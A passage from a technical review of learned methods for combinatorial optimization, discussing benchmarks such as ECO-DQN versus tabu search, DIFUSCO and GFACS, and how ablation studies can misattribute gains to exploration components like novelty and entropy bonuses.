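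Programs written by language models outperformed the classical solver in two cases. One program beat HGS on delivery problems with 3,000 to 30,000 customers, sizes at which Ba and colleagues found HGS to be weak. The comparison used language models from 2025, so it is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

Learned methods can win in a fair comparison. *Demonstrating Real Advantage of Machine-Learning-Enhanced Monte Carlo for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) compared similar implementations by actual running time and found that a random search with a learned component beat leading solvers on large, hard problems with binary variables.

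### What an ablation can credit to exploration

If a method does worse without a component, that component contributed something, but the result alone does not show how. *A Benchmark for Maximum Cut* (Nath and Kuhnle, 2024) traced the source of the success reported for ECO-DQN, a well-known learned method. The maximum cut problem is to split the nodes of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. ECO-DQN switches one node at a time between the groups and can undo earlier choices. Its neural network uses seven features of each node, including the gain from switching the node and the time since its last switch. *Tabu search*, a classical method that avoids repeating recent moves, also uses these two features.

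Nath and Kuhnle kept only those two features and replaced the neural network with linear regression. The results stayed the same or improved, and plain tabu search beat every learned method they tested except ANYCSP. *RELS-DQN*, a 2023 paper by Shao, Dey, Kuhnle and colleagues, had shown a small network matching ECO-DQN on this problem and beating greedy local search by 2–5%, but its main comparison did not include tabu search.

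The learned part sometimes helps. Feng and colleagues compared DIFUSCO, a learned solver for the travelling salesman problem, with the simple route-improvement rule it uses. The rule alone had a gap of 20.09%, and adding the learned part reduced it to 4.19%, although the conventional solver LKH-3 reached 0.03%. Feng and colleagues note that such gains usually appear when the underlying rule is weak, and that it is unclear whether a strong rule would also benefit.

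An ablation that changes two things at once is harder to interpret. Ba and colleagues tested GFACS, which trains a GFlowNet to guide a population of route-builders and improves their routes with classical local search. On round trips with fewer than 1,000 cities, the best route from the whole run had an average gap of 0.72%. When they switched off local search in the last round and counted only that round's routes, the gap was 31.64%. The increase reflects both the missing local search and the exclusion of routes from earlier rounds.

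It is easier to tell which component produced a benefit when the others are held fixed. Terranova and colleagues gave all their agents the same pretrained description of each graph, so that differences between the agents came from how they chose actions. Ali Taïga and colleagues compared novelty bonuses using the same learner for each.

Components can also depend on each other. Suppose an agent scores 50 with neither a novelty bonus nor self-imitation, 50 with either one alone, and 90 with both, because the bonus finds a good joint action and self-imitation makes the agent repeat it. Removing either component from the full agent lowers its score by 40 points. Researchers who added the two losses would credit the components with 80 points of improvement, although the total improvement is only 40.

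Even when only the entropy bonus changes, a higher score does not prove that the agent explored better. Ahmed and colleagues found that entropy can smooth the objective even when the agent uses exact gradients and takes no samples. The best learning rate may also differ with and without the bonus, so removing the bonus without retuning can exaggerate its value.

To test exploration directly, researchers can record when each agent first samples a joint action above a given reward, and how often it does so afterwards. If the agent with the bonus samples such actions sooner, the bonus improved exploration. If both agents sample them equally early and often, but only the agent with the bonus learns to repeat them, the bonus improved learning. Berseth's comparison of an agent with its own best episodes separates exploration from learning in a similar way.
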